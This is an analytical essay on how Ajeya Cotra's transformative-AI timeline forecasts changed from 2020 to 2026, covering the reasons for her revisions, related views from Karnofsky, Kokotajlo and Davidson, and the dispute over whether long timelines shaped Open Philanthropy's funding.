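| Probability of TAI | Year, Cotra in 2020 | Year, Cotra in 2022 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 | 14 |

Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI (TAI) by 2036, the year that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. She took this to mean that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

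She gave seven reasons, roughly in order of importance:

1. She lowered the bar for TAI to automating most of the work in machine learning.
2. She no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn as efficiently as people do.
3. She added the GPT-N anchor.
4. She expected AI to feed back into research. Profitable products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and AI systems would do some of the research themselves. Her report had simply extended past trends.
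5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale. Her model already gave this an 80% chance of continuing far enough, so the change was small.
6. Progress on some benchmarks was notably faster than forecasters had predicted.
7. She had set the amount of computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly ten times too low.

To explain the first reason, she imagined that human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist. If they had AI systems that made the whole field ten times faster, they would need only one year. Automating AI research would therefore change the world almost as soon as automating all of science would.

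The last item on the list, a plain error in the starting price of computing, may account for a quarter or more of the ten-year change in Cotra's median. A tenfold correction moves the forecast by about four years in the worked example, and by about two and a half at the growth rates Cotra assumed from 2025. The reasons for the change overlap, so nobody can divide the ten years neatly among them.

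She had underestimated how fast algorithms were already improving, which turned out to be one of her largest errors, and none of her seven reasons in 2022 corrected it. A reader asked whether she still expected the requirement to halve every two and a half years, when newer data suggested something closer to one year. Her fourth reason implied that algorithms would improve faster in the future, but it left the starting rate unchanged.

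Cotra also had some reasons to expect TAI later, which she considered much weaker. Chinchilla had raised the estimated amount of data a brain-sized model needs, and companies had been slower to sell useful products based on language models than she expected. AI revenue has since grown faster than she expected. In January 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had predicted about $17 billion in annualised AI revenue for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

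Some readers found the shape of the new forecast odd, because it adds nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then only one a year until 2050. Cotra replied that companies could raise spending quickly while budgets were small, but would find it much harder once they were spending tens of billions of dollars on training. The reader who raised this agreed that growth would slow, but said the forecast's shape would require being very sure that it would slow around 2040. That seems right, because if the slowdown could come in 2035 or 2050, the probability added each year should fall gradually.

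### Whom she credited

Cotra thanked Carl Shulman for help with three of the changes: the lower bar, the case for short training tasks, and the feedback into research. She also credited Christiano on the bar, Kokotajlo on short tasks, and Tom Davidson on the feedback, which he had worked out in more detail in his research. All four had argued with her about what the model should contain.

Cotra didn't thank Yudkowsky or give his argument that the brain is no guide to machines as a reason for shortening her timelines. Her forecast still bases the size of GPT-N, a hypothetical future model, on the brain. She also said she still didn't expect a sudden jump in ability when researchers stumble on some "deep core of intelligence", an idea she associated with short timelines.

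He had told Cotra that her dates were too late, and the next year she made them earlier. This doesn't show that he influenced her, since she gave other reasons specific enough to account for the change. Social pressure may have had some effect. Cotra wrote that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called them too short. She also suspected that she was revising her forecast too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable. She didn't know how to correct for either bias.

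### Cotra's forecasts in 2026

Cotra, who has since moved to METR, said in a February 2026 interview reposted as Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* that AI would probably beat the best human experts at everything they can do remotely from a computer by some point in the early 2030s. Such a system would easily meet her 2022 bar for TAI, so her median for TAI by that definition can hardly be later than the early 2030s. That median has moved at least several years earlier since 2022.

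In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that one system would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by then. By March she thought her software forecasts had been much too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she kept the 10% for full automation but called it a lot more likely within three to five years. For the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extend to rule it out in the near future.

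She had also been fairly sure that AI would not be able to write a paper from scratch for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of the year. By July an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result that Wiblin (2026) discusses among other evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In her forecasts for 2025, by contrast, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she was asked about, though she still came third among more than 400 people in that year's forecasting survey.

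### How close AI research is to her bar

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Cotra's 2022 bar requires AI to do most of the tasks and progress to speed up manyfold. A share of 26% meets neither requirement. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work. This calculation is crude, because cheap AI labour also lets researchers try things they would otherwise have skipped, but it shows how much the work left to people limits the speed-up.

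Her January 2026 definition of full automation is stricter still. It requires that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. At the time, she thought progress would basically stop if a company tried this.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for either measure. Anthropic put Claude's share at over 90% in September. Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of AI research, and takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. Models are harder to train for the remaining work, which is often messy and slow to give feedback. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and few people who accepted Cotra's original median would have expected it by 2026.

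### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky moved further than Cotra, bringing his median forward by nearly thirty years. In 2021 he gave TAI about a 50% chance by 2060, a forecast he explained in *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* on Cold Takes. In December 2025 he wrote that he put the chance above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so".

The criticism of Cotra's hardware forecast probably did little to change Holden Karnofsky's view. Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) quotes him saying that his view drew on many angles and was "not very sensitive" to how quickly computing gets cheaper. He would therefore have had little reason to change his mind when nostalgebraist or Barnett showed that the price forecast was unreliable.

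He gave the new estimate in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He accepted there that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. He thought that in an earlier exchange Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was. He gave Yudkowsky less credit, because Yudkowsky's hints of short timelines had been vague and hard to interpret. He didn't say what had changed his own estimate.

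### What Kokotajlo and Davidson kept

Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but not her anchors. In the same discussion, he recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030.

Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and chose inputs to match, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be certain. He says he uses models to refine his intuitions as well as to replace them. Another participant thought that Kokotajlo gave Cotra too much credit and that his later models obviously didn't build on hers, but Kokotajlo disagreed.

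He had earlier argued that everyone's timelines should come from some variation on her framework, which he compared to a climate model. He thought even people who consider data the bottleneck could use it. This flexibility makes the framework useful for comparing opinions. It also lets people who share the framework disagree about the date by decades, so if one of them turns out to be right, that is only partly because of the framework.

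By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, was basing its forecasts on measurements of existing systems. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) combines three methods of estimating when AI will automate coding, including ones based on METR's time horizons and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Each author chose their own weights for the methods. Cotra also weighted several anchors, but researchers can measure the new ones every few months.

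Davidson kept a computation requirement and Cotra's idea of effective compute. He replaced her fixed trends with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, and her single threshold with gradual automation. According to Astral Codex Ten, this brought the median forecast forward from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson published in early 2023, but someone who helped build the model recalled that a working spreadsheet existed by December 2021. Davidson was therefore developing this correction inside Open Philanthropy at about the time Yudkowsky published his critique. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, thinks the missing feedback is the main reason Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander disagrees, because AI's contribution to research had barely begun to matter when progress overtook her forecast. The timing supports Alexander's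 view for the years before 2026, since Anthropic's estimate for February was still under 1%.

### Did long timelines steer the money?

The discussion in which Karnofsky and Kokotajlo made these comments was mostly about funding. Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had let bad beliefs about AI control grants. His examples were the thirty-year median in Cotra's report and the roughly 5% risk of an AI catastrophe in Joe Carlsmith's. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that it would judge grants to his own institute by the views in the two reports.

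He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He said that friendly internal debate wouldn't count, and neither would a public statement that there was a 10% chance by 2036. He compared such a statement to a well-dressed man on a sinking ship telling passengers, while others try to get them into lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

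Some of the answers concerned Oxford, which Yudkowsky had singled out. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to each draw a probability curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, even if any one person is left out. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, added that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had timelines of ten to twenty years at the time.

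Ord's numbers are good evidence against the claim about Oxford, at least for the eight people in the exercise, but they aren't evidence about who controlled the money.

The former CHAI researcher thought Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020 was a reasonable summary, but didn't think those beliefs much affected grants for technical research. People almost always prefer to work on scenarios with short timelines or high risk, because they have more influence over those. Someone from Open Philanthropy once declined to give the researcher an opinion, so that grantees wouldn't adapt their views to please the funder.

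Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research believed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at cases with shorter timelines and greater risk than Yudkowsky described. He cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky said the chance of TAI within twenty years was an important reason AI was such a high priority.

A funder whose median forecast puts TAI thirty years away could still spend most of its budget preparing for the next fifteen. Suppose the funder gives TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and a grant does ten times as much good if TAI arrives by then as if it comes later. The early case then accounts for about 64% of the grant's expected value.

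Karnofsky said that he had managed Open Philanthropy's AI work in much this way, spending considerable time between 2016 and 2022 asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also argued that a good decision doesn't require a good forecast, and that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy, and some wanted him to spend as much as possible. Karnofsky is defending his own record here, and nobody can test what different grants would have done. But Cotra's account of 2022 supports one part of his case. She wrote that her new timelines implied spending more on AI risk, but that Open Philanthropy was already limited by how many good grants it could find and assess.

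Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied. He thought that if funders tell researchers the danger is probably distant and probably survivable, but worth a few papers just in case, they will get papers that do more harm than good. In his view, researchers know what their funders want to hear, and funders select those who say it. He suggested this might explain why the superforecasters Open Philanthropy paid had been so pessimistic about AI progress.

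One reply to the suggestion that forecasters were trying to please Open Philanthropy was that they would then have given much higher figures. In 2022 superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million, whereas Cotra had publicly forecast $1 billion for 2025. Yudkowsky answered that the forecasters might have guessed that Open Philanthropy secretly wanted to hear something more conservative than its own view, but he conceded that they may simply have been worse than Open Philanthropy at forecasting AI.

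His complaint about publicity has more support. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly, because they feared this would encourage others to build AI without convincing them it was dangerous. Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates, also reached the public only after ChatGPT. Before then, the best-known forecast connected with Open Philanthropy was Cotra's, and its median was thirty years away.

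The answers to Yudkowsky rest mostly on the memories of people who were involved, so outsiders can't check how much money went to each scenario. On the evidence these people gave, long timelines shaped Open Philanthropy's reputation more than its spending.

### Whether his argument persuaded anyone

Yudkowsky wrote that his 2021 critique had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy, as he had expected. Cotra's reasons and Karnofsky's acknowledgements are consistent with this. The former CHAI researcher read the critique but found it unconvincing, because comparisons between natural and human-made things seemed to work reasonably well in the few cases where people knew the answer.

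The researcher admitted that this support was thin. It came from an eight-page document, and the choice of what to measure was hard to reproduce. A better test would compare many more human-made products from 1950, 2000 and today with their natural counterparts. If engineers were about equally far behind nature in every field at each date, the brain would be a more credible guide to AI. Nobody at Open Philanthropy had run this test, and the researcher thought Davidson's work had been a better use of the time.

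Another participant asked how much such a weak argument should change anyone's mind, even if it is the best available. People can produce a strange argument for AGI in any year, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for that date. The researcher answered that someone who starts with almost no information can reasonably learn a lot from a poor source. Each is right in some cases, depending on whether the argument would have reached a different conclusion if the truth were different. The comparisons with natural products were supposed to show whether it would.

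### Two verdicts from 2026

In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the date. He agreed with her that AI improved because developers used more computation, that progress was smooth enough to measure, and that better algorithms worked like a multiplier on computation. He thought her conclusion was wrong because one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, was badly wrong. He cited Crox's date of 2030 as evidence that the model's structure was sound.

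The LessWrong writer who answered him thought this was far too generous. The writer argued that a forecast should be judged by whether it is correct, and that by this standard Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better. The writer also sided with Yudkowsky on method, and thought the report had probably made effective altruists' policies worse.

One reader of that reply suggested that Cotra shouldn't have published a date. The reader once had to forecast the market for carbon fibre in cars, found that reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and published a guide to the possibilities with no number in it. That was sensible for carbon fibre, but Open Philanthropy had to decide whether the chance of TAI by 2036 was above 10%, and it would have needed some estimate even if Cotra had kept hers private.

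Both verdicts treat TAI's arrival around 2030 as an established fact, but TAI has not arrived and nobody knows when it will. Wiblin concluded in July 2026 that people who expect AGI soon and people who don't still disagreed on several large questions, including how well AI's success at clearly specified work will carry over to messy work. Barnett said in December 2025 that Cotra's median was still reasonable for her original target, a tenfold increase in economic growth. His own median for that was about 2045.

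Scoring Yudkowsky is harder because he never published a probability distribution. A commenter in the funding dispute estimated his median from an even-odds bet Yudkowsky made in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and from a remark he made in late 2022 that implied a similar date. Both were partly jokes. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would look better than Cotra if AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before 2037 and worse if it arrived later, and gave the earlier arrival a 55% chance. Yudkowsky objected that he had mainly said nobody knew the date, and that he had called Cotra's date too late only because people insisted he name a direction.

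Even an early arrival of TAI wouldn't settle the argument about method. The spreadsheet gave TAI a slightly under 10% chance of arriving by 2030. Suppose it does arrive that year, from a training run of 10^28 FLOP, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020. Matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors. Alexander could say that the anchors were about right and only the growth rate was wrong, while Yudkowsky could say that a distribution covering 22 orders of magnitude was bound to include the answer.
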